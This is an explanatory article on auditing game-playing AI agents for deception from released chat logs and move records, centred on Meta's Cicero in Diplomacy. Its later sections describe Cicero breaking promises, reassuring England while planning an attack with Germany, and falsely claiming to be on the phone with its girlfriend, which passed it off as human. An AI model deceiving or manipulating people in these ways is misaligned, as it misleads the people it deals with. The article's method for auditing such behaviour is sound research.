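# Auditing game-playing AI agents for deception from public chat logs and move records

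## What counts as deception in a game record

AI agents now play many games in which players negotiate, bluff or hide which side they are on. Developers and researchers sometimes publish the game records, meaning the messages, moves and results, together with any private reasoning the software logged. Outsiders can then search a record for signs that an agent deceived the other players. In such a retrospective audit, the auditors did not set the conditions of play and cannot replay a turn to see what would have happened otherwise. Their findings therefore depend a good deal on what they decide to count as deception before they start reading.

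### The games

Much of the evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game for seven players. Each player runs one of the Great Powers of Europe just before the First World War and moves armies and fleets between provinces. The powers are assigned at random, and nothing else in the game depends on chance. Thirty-four provinces are supply centres, each supporting one unit, and a player who controls 18 of them wins.

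Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), every turn begins with 15 minutes of talks (30 minutes for the first turn). Players may talk privately in twos and threes and say anything they like, and nothing they say or sign binds them. Each player then secretly writes one order for each unit, and everyone reveals their orders at the same time.

The talks matter because all units are equally strong and a province holds only one, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. An attacker needs support from another unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the attack. The supporting unit may belong to a different player, but its order has to match the attacker's exactly. If an army in Bohemia supports an army going from Munich to Silesia, and the army in Munich goes to Tyrolia instead, the support is wasted. Players who want to cooperate therefore have to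 tell each other specific moves in advance, and an auditor can compare those messages with the orders they submit.

The rulebook describes a small lie. The Russian player tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, then orders it to stay. Germany, expecting Prussia to be empty, orders an army from Berlin to Prussia and a fleet from Kiel to Berlin, and neither can move. The rules also require a player who writes a legal order by mistake to carry it out, so auditors can usually, but not always, infer a player's intent from an order.

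In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, Mafia and Among Us, a moderator or the software secretly assigns a few players to a hostile side. Those players usually know one another, while everyone else knows only their own role. The hostile players eliminate others one at a time, and between eliminations the group discusses who is guilty and votes to expel a suspect. A werewolf who admits to being one when asked has more or less lost, so the role practically requires lying. Diplomacy, by contrast, permits lying but doesn't require it, and some strong players do without it.

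### Definitions that start from the speaker

Most people would say that a liar knows the statement is false. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with human players and Meta's Diplomacy agent Cicero. It uses a definition that Peskov and colleagues gave to Diplomacy players in 2020, under which someone who lies typically says what they know to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener.

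The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) describes the traditional account, in which a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner sends his interrogators to a cemetery, thinking his comrade is elsewhere, and the comrade turns out to be there. On the traditional account, the prisoner lied. A statement can also be a lie even if nobody believes it.

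Unlike lying, deception requires that somebody end up with a false belief, and it can be done without an untrue statement. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino that week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him the night before. Deception does not even need words, so a bet in poker can deceive although it is hard to call it a lie.

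In a 1977 article on the intent to deceive, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan defined deception more broadly. In their view, one person deceives another by causing or sustaining a false belief, or by removing or preventing a true one. They held that a person can do any of these by omission, and without intending to. Many philosophers think deception must be intentional, and some hold that keeping a person ignorant of something is not deception.

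Chisholm and Feehan defined lying more strictly than most. They held that a lie is a breach of faith, so a speaker can lie only when he thinks the listener has good reason to take him at his word. The philosopher Thomas Carson, who also ties lying to a guarantee of truth, considers two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their positions and expect the same in return. He concludes that they are not lying to each other. The same may be true of Diplomacy players, who all know that promises in the game are not binding.

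Diplomacy players probably do not discount everything they are told. In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, human players marked each incoming message as true or as a suspected lie, and they suspected only 7.1% of the messages from other humans. People who discounted everything would have marked far more. The rules allow lying, which bears on whether anyone should be blamed for it, but players evidently still rely on what others tell them.

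### Definitions that start from the effect

All of this presupposes a speaker with beliefs and intentions, and whether an AI agent has any is in dispute. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) tries to avoid the dispute by defining deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others, in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. An agent can meet this definition without literally believing or wanting anything. Its behaviour must regularly produce false beliefs, and the best explanation of that pattern must be that the agent is optimising for something other than the truth, such as winning. The paper defends the definition on practical grounds, arguing that behaviour that would count as deceptive in a human carries the same risks whatever is going on inside the machine.

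A later survey with the same short title, *AI Deception* (2025), defines deception similarly but also requires the receiver to act on the false belief in a way that benefits the AI system. This requirement makes sense for games, where a score shows who gained.

Others think the mental vocabulary is harder to drop. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that an agent with no beliefs cannot really mislead anyone, and that worries about scheming AI are already worries about intentions. The paper settles for a functional view, on which a model has a belief if ascribing it makes sense of the model's behaviour. It warns, however, that such beliefs are less stable and much more dependent on context than those of people or animals.

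*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) offers a compromise that an auditor can use. It adapts a definition by Ward and colleagues, in which the deceiver intentionally causes the target's decision, the target believes something false, and the deceiver does not believe it. For algorithms, the paper replaces the last condition with a behavioral one, that the algorithm does not operate as though the claim were true. Suppose a Diplomacy agent announces that its army is leaving Prussia, but its other orders only make sense if the army stays. An auditor can see this mismatch without having to decide what the agent believes.

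Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, raises a different objection. He accepts that the definition from Park and colleagues is useful for classifying risks, but finds it too coarse to explain why a system misled someone. He imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time the program trades and keeps quiet, which looks exactly like deceit, but nothing in the program selects silence because of what the user will then believe. Shkolnikov also argues that a goal that comes with an assigned role is not automatically the model's own. This applies directly to hidden-role games, where the instruction to play a werewolf supplies the reason to deceive.

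Park and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They reply that even if language models only play roles, the models can learn to adopt deceptive ones, sometimes when nobody expects it, and the harm is the same. The two sides are largely answering different questions. The record may hold evidence about whether the werewolf's victims came to believe something false, but a game of Werewolf can't settle whether the model would deceive without being assigned the role.

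The word "systematic" matters too. It rules out the coin-flipping program, at least if the auditor looks at enough runs, because the program's silences would prove unrelated to the trades. It also means that a single suspicious message is only a candidate for deception until the auditor has seen what the agent does in comparable situations. For game records, a reasonable working definition of deception is causing a false belief in another player in order to gain something, though "in order to" leaves the dispute about intent unresolved.

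### One exchange, read four ways

A broken commitment is a narrower concept and easier to work with. It is a move that a player stated or agreed to but left out of their final orders, whatever the reason. An invented exchange, set in autumn 1901 of the rulebook's sample game, shows how different this can be from a lie. Russia has a fleet next to Sweden, a supply centre that nobody owns yet. Germany has a fleet in Denmark, also next to Sweden, and an English fleet is nearby in the North Sea. If Germany and Russia both order their fleets to Sweden, the fleets block each other and Russia doesn't take the centre. So Russia asks what the German fleet will do.

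| Case | What Germany wrote | Germany's plan at that moment | Germany's final order | What Russia expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of plan | "My fleet will hold in Denmark" | Hold | Move to Sweden | Hold |
| Slip | "My fleet will hold in Denmark" | Hold | Move to Sweden, entered by mistake | Hold |
| Lie | "My fleet will hold in Denmark" | Move to Sweden | Move to Sweden | Hold |
| Misleading truth | "The English fleet worries me, and Denmark needs guarding" | Move to Sweden | Move to Sweden | Hold |

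In the change-of-plan example, Germany meant what it wrote, then changed its mind after hearing a rumour about Russia. It broke a commitment but did not lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues count an unannounced change of plan as deception because it leaves the listener with a false belief to act on. On the traditional philosophical account, it is deception only if Germany noticed the misunderstanding and kept quiet to benefit from it, which Chisholm and Feehan would call deception by omission.

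In the opposite case, a true message misleads. Germany really is worried and Denmark does need guarding, so the message contains no false statement. It also makes no promise, so a check of promises against orders would not flag it, even though it deceives Russia.

An auditor should worry most that the change of plan, the slip and the lie leave identical messages and orders. They differ only in what the player planned when sending the message, or in whether the player later made an error. An apology afterwards does not help much, since a player who claims to have typed the wrong order may be covering up a deliberate betrayal. An auditor who looked only at the map would miss all four cases, because the fleets block each other and the German fleet ends the turn in Denmark, just as Russia expected.

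### What the auditor can compare

The table's columns show what an auditor would like to know about every message: what the player said, what the player planned when saying it, what the player then did, and what the listener believed. A full Diplomacy record normally contains the messages and the orders, but the player's plans and the listener's beliefs are much harder to obtain.

Auditors can check a player's plans only if someone recorded them at the time. Cicero is unusual because it generates messages from a set of planned moves, its "intent", which researchers can log. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked the human players for their planned moves before each round of talks. This is better than guessing, but a plan recorded before the talks may be out of date by the fifth message. Asking an agent about its plans afterwards is no substitute. Shkolnikov describes a language model that is asked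 to choose a secret number and replies only that it has done so. When a user later asks for the number, the model may give one that was never fixed beforehand, because the question itself changes the state from which the model answers.

Direct evidence of what players believed is even rarer. Some experiments have players mark the messages they distrust. Otherwise the auditor has to infer belief from actions, such as a supporting order that makes sense only if the player trusted a promise. Beliefs are easier to infer in hidden-role games, where the record usually shows each player's role. If a werewolf claims to be a villager, the auditor can tell that the claim is false and that the speaker had the information to know it. The votes then give at least a rough idea of who believed the claim.

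This makes definitions by effect somewhat less appealing. They don't require the auditor to infer the agent's mental state, but they do require knowing what the other player believed, which ordinary records seldom contain. This is presumably one reason so much of the research measures broken commitments and marked lies, which can be counted, rather than deception itself. Wongkamjan and colleagues give this reason for their own choice.

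### Counting hits and false alarms

Any method of marking messages as deceptive, whether a person or a program applies it, flags some honest messages and misses some deceptive ones. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are deceptive, and recall is the share of deceptive messages that the method flags. Measuring either requires reference labels, and the results can depend on whether those labels came from the sender, the receiver, a rule or a model.

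A detector's precision, the share of flagged messages that are actually deceptive, depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all messages that are deceptive. For example, a detector might catch 70% of deceptive messages (its recall) and wrongly flag 5% of honest ones. In a set of 1,000 messages of which 40 are deceptive, it catches 28 and raises 48 false alarms, so its precision is 28 out of 76, or 37%. In a set of 500 deceptive and 500 honest messages, the same detector catches 350 and raises 25 false alarms, so its precision is 93%. Accuracy is a poor measure for the first set, because a program that called every message honest would be right 96% of the time.

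In the games with Cicero, human players marked 318 of their 7,395 messages as lies, or about 40 in a thousand. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested their automatic detector of broken commitments on some 4,800 messages and found a recall of 0.71 and a precision of 0.51, so roughly half of the flags were wrong. Even the correct flags can include changes of plan and slips as well as lies, because the detector only identifies broken commitments.

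## Which game records are public and what is missing from them

Some published game records include every move but no conversations, and others leave out the conversations of players who didn't want them published. An auditor needs to know about these gaps before counting anything, because a withheld conversation can look the same in a data file as no conversation.

### Cicero's league games

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league on webDiplomacy.net between August and October 2022. According to Meta AI, it sent an average of 130 messages per game, or roughly 5,200 in all. Nobody told the opponents during play that one of the seven players was a machine. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Meta's researchers told them after the experiment and only then asked for permission to publish their conversations with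 the agent.

The games are in the project's official GitHub repository. The repository's guide, Facebook Research's *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus* (2022), lists a folder of games in JSON format and web pages for viewing them. The folder includes only conversations with players who consented. A permissive MIT licence covers the repository, apart from one subfolder of display and connection tools. The trained models have a separate non-commercial licence, and anyone who wants them has to email for a password.

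*AI Deception*, by Park and colleagues, takes its main examples of deception by Cicero from a game listed in its references as "Game 438141. Cicero is FRANCE. Dialogue with E,G,R shown". The letters presumably stand for England, Germany and Russia. The record omits what Cicero told Austria, Italy and Turkey, half of its negotiating partners.

The research archive Zenodo also holds a deposit by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy*. It is one 52.7 MB zip file, labelled in its filename as the data for the paper's figures and tables. Neither the repository's guide nor the deposit's description lists Cicero's logged intents. An auditor should plan to work without them, but search the files before concluding that they are absent.

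Because Cicero's code is open, a researcher could in principle give it a released position and conversation and see what it plans. The new plan might differ from the one behind the original message, because planning involves some random sampling and Cicero's language model takes in the agent's conversations with all six other players. Someone who has only three of those conversations cannot recreate the model's full input. Wongkamjan and colleagues analysed intents from 24 new games that they ran themselves, in which they logged 2,632 sets of planned moves from Cicero and collected 1,328 from human players.

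### The webDiplomacy messages

Cicero learned to write messages from a much larger collection of 40,408 games that people had played on webDiplomacy, containing 12,901,662 messages. Before handing the games over, webDiplomacy ran software to remove personal information. The researchers tested this software on 100 games that people had redacted by hand, and it caught everything those people had caught. That result doesn't show how many harmless words the software also removed, which could matter if a redacted word was the name of a province or a player.

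Meta's researchers wrote in the *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that they would not release these messages publicly and that only the paper's authors could use them. Meta did give others access, however. Meta AI's *Request for proposals* (2022) offered the collection to universities and non-governmental organisations that submitted a one- or two-page proposal by 24 February 2023. Meta's decision was final, and successful applicants had to accept further terms. Wongkamjan and colleagues thank Meta for access to the games. Meta AI's *Request for Proposals* page still lists the call as open, years after the deadline.

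A second team can check a published result on these games only if Meta has also given it access, and an independent auditor with no university or charity affiliation cannot apply. The same restriction prevents outsiders from fully checking some of Meta's own work on honesty. When preparing the model that inferred players' intents from their messages, the researchers scored each turn by how likely it was to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", then dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores. Outsiders can follow the method, but without the messages they can't tell how many of the dropped turns contained lies, or how many lies remained.

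The collection would still not settle questions about planning, because nobody asked these players what they intended when they wrote their messages. Any intents attached to the messages are a model's guesses.

### Other records of human games

Some smaller Diplomacy archives are easier to obtain, though each suits only certain questions. *No Press Diplomacy Dataset* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 150,000 human games played without negotiation, so there are no promises to check. *Diplomacy Betrayal Dataset* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) provides sequences of play between allies under an open licence that requires only attribution. The sequences were chosen so that half end in betrayal, which helps in looking for warning signs but makes the dataset useless for estimating how often alliances fail. Of these archives, only the *Diplomacy* dataset that Peskov and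 colleagues published in 2020 includes senders' own labels for their lies, in 17,289 messages from 12 games.

Researchers of hidden-role games have mostly used records from websites where people play Mafia for fun. De Ruiter and Kachergis built *The Mafiascum Dataset* (2018) from an online forum. They also describe an earlier collection by Zhou and Sung of 1,192 games from a Chinese website. Those games had six to eight players and a three-minute deadline for each elimination. Only one player in each game was a deceiver, so the collection has no examples of deceivers backing up each other's stories.

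In online Mafia, the daytime discussion usually takes place in a public thread, while the Mafia choose their victim by private message. A collection made from the public threads therefore has what the deceivers told everyone else but lacks what they told one another, which would be the best evidence of their plans. Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero note in *Putting the Con in Context* (2022) that forum games often have complicated rules, which makes it hard to isolate the strategies that players use to deceive or to catch deceivers. An auditor who pools games with different special roles may measure the effects of the rules instead of deception.

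### Tournaments between language models

When all the players are language models, nobody has to consent, and organisers can log both sides of every conversation. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) released logs of 999 games involving 49 models, which anyone can download. In each game, seven players talk in private pairs, make public pitches and vote each other out, and the eliminated players then choose the winner. The JSON logs contain the private and public messages, the votes, the players' stated reasons for them, and the name of the model behind each player.

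Murphy's logs include a model's reasoning only where the company providing the model exposes it, so one company's models may appear to plan more betrayals than another's simply because more of their reasoning is visible. The dataset also contains only completed games, so runs that broke down halfway are missing. Murphy retired some models because they performed badly, ran unreliably or cost too much, so the pool of opponents changed over time.

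The Elimination Game is a similar tournament with eight models per game. Its rules limit a public statement to 80 words and the three private exchanges in each round to 70, 50 and 30 words. *Elimination Game Benchmark* (lechmazur) includes rankings and a long list of quotations from the logs under the heading "Sample Entertaining Emergent Text". The list names the model behind each quotation but not the game, the round or the intended audience. When a model writes about hiding its true intentions, the reader can't tell whether it was writing to an ally or reasoning privately. Readers also can't estimate how common such remarks are, because the quotations were chosen for entertainment.

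### Preparing an audit

The auditor should define the question before reading any messages. The work by Park and colleagues began as a critique of Meta's claim that Cicero was honest. One of the agent's developers had written that it was designed to "never intentionally backstab". A single clear counterexample can refute a "never", but it can't show how often something happens. Measuring frequency requires a question with a unit and a denominator, such as "Of the messages in which Cicero promised a particular order for the current turn, in what share was that order missing from its final orders?" The auditor should also decide in advance what counts as a promise, and whether doubtful cases such as "I'll probably hold" qualify.

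A program can match most messages to orders, because each message has a game, a turn, a sender and a recipient, and each set of orders has a game, a turn and a power. Promises about later turns need more care. In Cicero's games, players could not talk during retreats or during winter turns, when they build and disband units. If Cicero promised in autumn not to build a fleet, the auditor has to check the winter orders. A program that checks only the autumn orders will find no fleet being built and count the promise as kept.

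A Diplomacy player may be holding six private conversations at once, and a display that prints them one after another hides the order of events. The auditor should merge each player's conversations into a single sequence by time stamp, keeping track of who could see each message. The order can determine whether the messages show deception. In the example that Park and colleagues call premeditated deception, Cicero reassured England after agreeing with Germany to attack. If the reassurance had come first, the same messages could record a change of plan.

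A Diplomacy game has seven players, who form 21 pairs, and the AI agent Cicero belongs to only six of them. The public file for game 438141 contains three of the 21 conversations. A warning from Italy to Germany would not appear in the file, although it might explain what Germany did next. Auditors should therefore label missing conversations differently from conversations in which nobody wrote anything.

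If there is too much to read, sampling whole games is better than sampling single messages. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) tests a deception detector on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, drawn from the 12 games that Peskov and colleagues published. This is reasonable for testing a detector, but messages from the same game are not independent. A single betrayal may produce a dozen deceptive messages, and someone who reads only one of them may miss the earlier promise needed to understand it. Cicero's league games are few enough that a small team could read everything that is public.

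The auditor should record every exclusion and its reason, such as unfinished games or messages that redaction has made unreadable. Murphy is a good model, with a published list of the games behind the paper's results and code that repeats the filtering. Without such a list, a second auditor who gets a different rate won't know whether the two auditors disagree about deception or counted different games.

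### What missing messages do to a rate

Suppose an agent sent 1,000 messages, 600 of them to players who consented. An auditor reads those 600 and finds that 12, or 2%, contain a broken commitment. Anywhere from none to all of the 400 withheld messages might also contain one, so the total for all 1,000 messages is between 12 and 412, a rate of 1.2% to 41.2%.

More generally, if *s* is the share of messages released, *r* the rate among them and *x* the unknown rate among the rest, the overall rate is *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *x*. Since *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, the range of possible overall rates is 1 − *s* wide, here 40 percentage points. Collecting ten times as much data would make the 2% figure more precise, but it would hardly narrow this range if players withheld the same share of messages.

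The top of that range is absurd, of course, because it requires every withheld message to be a broken promise, greetings included. The auditor can narrow the range by making assumptions, and should state them:

| Assumption about the withheld messages | Their rate | Rate over all messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 1.2% to 41.2% |
| At most 15% contain a promise | 0% to 15% | 1.2% to 7.2% |
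| Their rate is between one and three times the released rate | 2% to 6% | 2% to 3.6% |
| Their rate equals the released rate | 2% | 2% |

Anyone who quotes the 2% as the agent's overall rate is assuming the last row, usually without saying so. That assumption is hard to defend for Cicero's games, because the players decided whether to consent after they knew how their games had gone and that one opponent had been a machine. A player whom Cicero had betrayed might well refuse out of embarrassment or annoyance at having been an unwitting test subject, or might be eager to see the betrayal in print. Players who had lied to Cicero also had reasons to refuse. It isn't obvious which way the bias runs, so even the third row, which assumes that withheld conversations are never more honest than released ones, needs an argument.

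A single refusal could also remove messages from several games with the same person. The 40 games had 240 seats besides Cicero's, so if people filled all of them, each of the 82 opponents played about three games on average.

Some of this can be checked. Dividing the number of Cicero's messages in the released files by the roughly 5,200 it sent gives an estimate of *s*. The share of released messages that contain a promise gives a starting point for the second row. The 24 games run by Wongkamjan and colleagues offer a comparison that doesn't depend on players agreeing to publication afterwards. However, those players knew from the start that they were facing a bot and may have provoked different behaviour from it.

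The most useful check is probably to compare how often Cicero attacked the players who consented with how often it attacked those whose conversations are missing. Players reveal their orders to everyone, so a game file can include the moves even without the conversation. If Cicero attacked the second group much more, the released messages probably make it look more honest than it was. Similar attack rates would make the narrower ranges easier to believe, though Cicero could still have lied more to one group while attacking both equally often.

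## Close reading of Cicero's Diplomacy transcripts

Bakhtin and colleagues, who developed Cicero, wrote that they had controlled its dialogue so that it would be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", a claim outsiders could test against the released games. They also reported that Cicero's mean score in the 40 league games was 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. An equal split among seven players would give 14.3%. Cicero came second among the 19 participants who played five or more games, and first in an eight-game tournament with 21 entrants.

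Together, these claims suggest that an agent can beat people at a game known for betrayal without betraying them much. Park and colleagues read the transcripts and reached a very different conclusion, calling Cicero "an expert liar" in *AI Deception*. They disagree partly because several of the disputed messages concern things that Meta's honesty mechanism didn't control.

### How Meta tried to make Cicero honest

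Cicero has a planning module that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* explains that the planner outputs an intent, which is a set of moves for Cicero and for the player it is talking to, and that this goes into the language model's prompt along with the board and the message history. If the plan has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the language model might generate a request for that support.

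Cicero's language model needed training examples that paired messages with plans, but records of human games contain only messages and final orders. Pairing each message with the orders that followed would have taught the model to lie. If a player promised to support England and then attacked it, a model trained on that pair would learn to write friendly promises when the plan was to attack.

Meta's researchers therefore trained a separate "intent model" to read a conversation and predict the orders that honest players would submit after it. They trained it on what they called a "truthful" subset of the games, which left out the turns most likely to provoke complaints about lying. In the supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues define a turn's "lie score" as

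*L* = max over *i*, *j* of Σ *P*(*i* sends *m* to *j* at the start of the next turn),

where the sum runs over a list of possible complaints *m*. A turn scores highly if at least one player seems likely to complain to another. The method is clever, but it can only find the kinds of lies that people protest about. A victim who never noticed the lie, or who preferred to say nothing, would leave little trace.

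The researchers then used the intent model to label every message in the collection with the moves it implied. For each label, they cut the conversation off at that message so later changes of plan could not affect the result, and added two invented messages in which both players said they had entered those orders. On a small hand-labelled test set, 97% of the predicted moves matched the content of the message, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

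As a result, a promise of support was labelled "support" even if the player who wrote it was lying. Park and colleagues' statement that Meta trained Cicero on the truthful subset is slightly misleading. Meta used that subset to train the model that did the labelling. The model that wrote Cicero's messages learned from the whole collection, including the deceptive messages, with labels that treated each message as sincere. Excuses and small talk, which imply no moves, were also in the training data.

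During play, the planner supplied the intent. For the current turn, Cicero's half of the intent was the orders it planned to submit at that moment. Bakhtin and colleagues say that this choice maximises Cicero's honesty. For the other player's half, the software picked the move that was best for Cicero from those the player was reasonably likely to make. It recomputed the plan every time Cicero sent or received a message, and Cicero submitted the latest version at the end of the turn.

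The language model did not always follow the plan it received. Two expert players, both co-authors of the paper, judged messages it wrote for 126 game situations and found 93% of the messages consistent with the plan. The figure was 83% when the model saw the board but no plan, and 76% when it saw only the conversation. Agreement between words and plans therefore doesn't prove honesty, since most messages matched the plan even when the model had not seen it.

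Meta added filters to catch the failures. One removed messages that made Cicero's planned moves seem less likely. Bakhtin and colleagues report that in a test on 1,013 messages marked by experts, it caught 65% of the messages it should have removed. Another filter predicted how all the players would act after each candidate message and rejected messages that would leave Cicero worse off, to stop it from telling its victims about planned attacks. That is a sensible precaution in Diplomacy, but when Cicero kept quiet about something, the filter may have blocked a more candid message because sending it would have left Cicero worse off.

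### What the mechanism left out

The link between plans and messages was much weaker for later turns. An intent also included moves up to the next movement turn, but a model trained to imitate people chose those instead of the planner. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the future board was too uncertain to make careful planning worthwhile, so they saved time by giving the imitation model the current turn's plan and letting it fill in the rest.

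Suppose Cicero promised in spring to stay out of the English Channel in autumn. The promise would reflect what a human player in the same position would probably have proposed. The planner would not yet have chosen any autumn orders. In autumn it would make a new plan, and the promise would affect that plan only as part of the conversation history. Many promises between Diplomacy players, including alliances, truces and demilitarised zones, extend beyond the current turn.

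Even within a turn, Cicero's words put only light pressure on its orders. When choosing its own move *a*, the planner maximised

*u*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*),

where *u*(*a*) is the expected value of the move and τ(*a*) is the probability that a human would play it after the same conversations. The constant λ sets how much that probability counts, and for Cicero's own moves it was 0.003. Take a move that breaks a promise and that the imitation model considers a hundred times less likely than the move that keeps it. The penalty is 0.003 × log 100, or about 0.014. If values run from 0 to 1, as scores do, Cicero would break the promise for an expected gain of about 1.4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues used a larger constant when predicting other players, so the software expected conversation to guide their moves more than its own.

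Meta's public descriptions of Cicero's foresight do not quite agree. The launch announcement, *Cicero AI negotiates, persuades, and cooperates with people*, says Cicero can work out that it will need a particular player later in the game and then plan how to win that player's favour. The research paper says Cicero considered dialogue only in relation to the current turn's actions, and did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. The paper is probably the better guide, because it describes the calculations. By its account, Cicero had nowhere to store a plan to befriend England now and betray it three turns later.

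### What Park and colleagues found

Park and colleagues counted a commitment as honest only if the speaker meant it when making it and then kept it. They searched the released transcripts for commitments that failed either requirement, and added examples that other people had posted online.

| Example | Cicero's power | What Cicero did | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea | France | Planned an invasion with Germany, promised England protection, then told Germany it was ready | Released file of game 438141 |
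| Demilitarised zone | France | Agreed to one with England, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England | Released file of game 438141 |
| Non-aggression agreement | Austria | Attacked Russia despite the agreement | Social media post by Belfield, 2022 |
| Phone call | Not stated | Blamed an absence on a call with its girlfriend | Social media post by Emily Dinan, one of Cicero's developers, 2022 |

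The phone message is the most obviously false. Cicero's infrastructure had failed for ten minutes, and when Cicero came back, a player asked where it had been. Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its "[girlfriend]". (The brackets appear in Park and colleagues' version.) None of Meta's honesty measures applied to a message like this, because it wasn't about moves and so couldn't contradict a plan. Human players presumably give this sort of excuse all the time.

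Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. That is possible, but they offer no evidence about how the other player reacted. Bakhtin and colleagues report that no message during the league games indicated that a player thought Cicero was a machine, although one player voiced a suspicion afterwards. Whether or not the excuse helped, Cicero falsely presented itself as human to a player who had not been told it was a machine.

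In the Austrian example, the Russian player asked Cicero why it had attacked. Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take some guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. Park and colleagues present this as Cicero explaining its deception. The attack did break an agreement, but the explanation is poor evidence of why Cicero attacked. Bakhtin and colleagues report that the language model commonly had trouble explaining the reasons behind a complex set of moves, and they trained a filter to catch bad justifications. The answer reads like something a human playing Austria would say, which is what the model had learned to produce.

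Two of the four examples come from a single game. Park and colleagues write that Cicero "systematically" betrayed its allies and that they found "numerous" unreported deceptions, but they do not give counts for either, or say how many promises Cicero made or kept. In more than 5,000 messages, a few vivid examples would turn up whether Cicero broke 1% of its promises or 30%. The developers call Cicero "largely honest" and concede that it "occasionally" contradicted its plans, but they do not say how often either. Wongkamjan and colleagues later used a program to count broken commitments in games of their own.

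Park and colleagues also say that repeated deception helped Cicero win game 438141, where it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. One game can't show this, because Cicero was a strong tactical player and might have won anyway. Experiments in which Cicero can't send messages could test the claim.

### The North Sea, message by message

The first example in the table is the most important, because Park and colleagues call it premeditated. Cicero was playing France. The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, an article by two of the paper's authors, confirms that people were playing both Germany and England. The messages went as follows:

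1. Cicero wrote to Germany about invading the North Sea and asked which of them should move there. They agreed to invade.
2. Cicero wrote to England and agreed to defend the English position in the North Sea if anyone invaded.
3. Cicero returned to Germany, said they were ready and told Germany to move in. It added that England thought France was supporting him.

The article interprets the first message as part of a plan to trick England. Asking who should move to the North Sea shows an interest in attacking, but the message doesn't mention deceiving anyone. The third message is much harder to read as innocent.

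The published account ends there and doesn't include the orders. An auditor would need to get them from the game file, along with each message's turn. Park and colleagues say the messages in their figure are a selection, so the auditor should also look for any others sent in between, particularly from England.

The promise to England could have been about the current turn or later ones. Because orders are simultaneous, France could not wait to see whether someone invaded before helping. If the promise was about the current turn, keeping it meant ordering a French fleet next to the North Sea, for example in the English Channel or Belgium, to support the English fleet in advance. If it was about later turns, it belonged to the part of the intent that came from the imitation model, and the current turn's orders can't show whether Cicero kept it.

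Assuming the messages all concern one turn, the orders would show which promises Cicero broke. If a French fleet supported Germany's move into the North Sea, Cicero kept its promise to Germany and broke its promise to England. If the fleet supported England instead, Cicero misled Germany, and the audit was wrong to identify England as the victim. If the fleet went elsewhere, Cicero broke both promises, and the talk of invasion had little to do with its moves.

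None of these outcomes would show what Cicero was planning when it wrote to England, because a deliberate trick and a late change of plan can produce the same orders.

### Three explanations of the same messages

One possible explanation is that Cicero planned to attack England throughout and reassured England to make the attack easier. Some of the software's features make this possible. When planning a joint attack, Cicero assumed the victim did not know about the plan when predicting the victim's moves. The filter that rejected messages likely to hurt Cicero's position would also have removed frank replies to England, since a warned player defends better. Another filter was meant to block messages that contradicted Cicero's plan, including false reassurances, but it missed about a third of them.

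Such a trick would be simpler than the word "premeditated" suggests. The intent contained only moves, so it could not include a step such as "reassure England first". The language model would have written several candidate replies, and the filters would have let through one that happened to be both false and useful.

Each of Cicero's messages may have matched its plan at the time. In that case, Cicero planned an attack while talking to Germany. A message from England then made cooperation look more valuable, and the new plan included defending the North Sea. Later, the calculation changed again. Because the software recomputed the plan after every message, this could all have happened within the league's five-minute negotiation period.

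Cicero may have been imitating how people talk, with little connection between its messages and its plan. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that hostile plans sometimes gave the language model unfamiliar input, because people seldom tell a victim honestly about an attack. The model may have relied on the conversation instead, and the natural reply to a neighbour who wants protection is "yes". The third message can also be explained without a plan. The language model had the reassurance to England in its input, and it had learned from many people who boasted to an ally about fooling someone.

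The three explanations make different predictions about data that Meta could have logged, and about what would happen if researchers gave the released model the same conversation with a different plan.

| Explanation | Logged plan when Cicero reassured England | Logged plan when it returned to Germany | Reply to England if researchers set the plan to "attack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned trick | Attack | Attack | Reassuring, but franker with the filter for costly messages switched off |
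| Changed plan | Defend | Attack | No longer reassuring |
| Imitated talk | Could be anything | Could be anything | Reassuring with or without that filter |

The best evidence would be Cicero's logged plans, ideally together with the candidate messages that its filters rejected. Logs showing that Cicero planned to defend the North Sea when it wrote to England would rule out a planned trick. If they showed that it planned to attack, the rejected messages would help to distinguish a trick from imitation. Finding that the software had discarded honest replies because they would hurt Cicero's position would suggest a trick.

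Researchers without the logs can still try the test in the last column of the table. Facebook Research's guide to the released code includes a command that runs Cicero against an imitation-only version. If that version reassures England just as readily, the planner probably had little to do with the message. To allow for randomness and for the three missing conversations, researchers would need to generate many replies and try different guesses about what the missing messages said.

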